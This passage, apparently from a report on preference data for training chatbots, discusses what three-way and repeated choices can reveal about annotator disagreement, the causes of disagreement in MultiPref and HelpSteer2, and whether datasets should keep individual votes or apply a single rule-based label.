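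Having people choose among three answers can distinguish two opposed groups from people who are indifferent. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one gives the answers scores of 2, 0 and −2 while the other gives them −2, 0 and 2. If people choose according to the three-answer version of the Bradley–Terry model, the first and third answers each get 44% of the choices and the second gets 12%. Indifferent people would choose each answer a third of the time.

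Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem to show that one three-way choice per person can reveal the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem requires that people's scores be a weighted sum of known features of the answers, that the answers vary enough, and that people's tastes be unrelated to which answers they see. In an experiment with two simulated groups of annotators with opposite tastes, three-way choices raised accuracy from 52% to 58% for one group and from 55% to 58% for the other. Models trained with the true group labels reached 76% and 77%, so the groups were still hard to find even though they were identifiable in theory.

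*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices on a pair reveal only its vote share. Developers can also ask the same people to choose again, which shows how much of the disagreement is stable, by the same reasoning as the repeated-label test described earlier. A "no preference" option shows how many people are indifferent or unable to choose. The paper tests these results only on synthetic data.

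| What each person provides | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| One forced choice between two answers | The pair's vote share |
| The same forced choice twice | Also how much of the disagreement is stable |
| One choice with a "no preference" option | Also how many people have no preference |
| One choice among three answers | The distribution of tastes, under the conditions above |
| Many choices between varied pairs | That person's tastes, if scores depend on known features |

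*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of repeated comparisons, two populations can produce the same votes even though their average satisfaction ranks the answers in opposite orders.

### Why annotators prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines individual votes from two datasets based mainly on real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where all the preferences were slight. The researchers classified the causes of disagreement in a sample of these pairs, sometimes giving more than one cause for a pair. The table shows the most common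 causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Many of these disagreements therefore concern style. The researchers conclude that the disagreements mostly reflect individual preferences rather than annotator errors. This is plausible, but the researchers assigned the causes themselves.

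Reward models that give each response a single score were poor at finding the pairs that strongly divided people. They scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on every vote instead of the majority label didn't help. One likely reason is that two responses can get similar scores either because people are indifferent or because they are evenly split between strong preferences. The best distributional models reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, still far from reliable.

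### Preserving disagreement or applying one standard

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that preference datasets should preserve human label variation even where it doesn't improve model performance, because it represents the plurality of human values. In their account, researchers first treated this variation as noise, then as a signal that could improve models, and should now treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They point out that major public preference datasets either have one annotator per pair or merge the votes into a single label.

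They recommend recruiting annotators as a survey would, from a defined target population, and releasing each annotator's preferences. They also recommend collecting ratings as well as comparisons, and keeping ties separate from disagreement, since several people who choose "tie" agree with one another.

The case for releasing individual votes is strong, but the claim about values needs more support. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite the study of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 as evidence that annotation errors explain less than a quarter of disagreements. However, the study's error category covers mistakes in the chatbots' answers, not careless voting, and the most common cause of disagreement in the study is answer length. A preference for shorter answers is worth respecting, but it is a weak example of a conflict between values.

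Some judgements need a single answer, even when the data preserves the annotators' disagreement. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to reveal private home addresses, and seven annotators say an answer breaks the rule while three say it doesn't. The three may have misread the rule, or they may think it is too strict. Either way, the chatbot shouldn't reveal addresses to 30% of users. The company needs one answer for this case so that people know what the rule allows and can challenge decisions that depart from it, although the disagreement may be a sign that the rule is unclear.

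Xu, Santosh and Plank allow for such cases. They compare them to a court that issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions. A dataset could do the same by storing the individual votes and reasons alongside the final decision. A single standard still leaves the disagreement over values to whoever writes the rules, and Halpern and colleagues note that a chatbot's written principles are themselves a product of combining preferences. Opinion data are useful for deciding what the rule should be, but applying it requires a hard label.

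Developers should therefore ask annotators separately which answer they prefer and whether an answer breaks a rule. In the experiment with tricky prompts, a standard reward model trained only on harmlessness votes scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, compared with 25% for the model trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness votes. But the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts, so developers need both sets of votes to train a chatbot, with a record of which question the annotator was answering each time.
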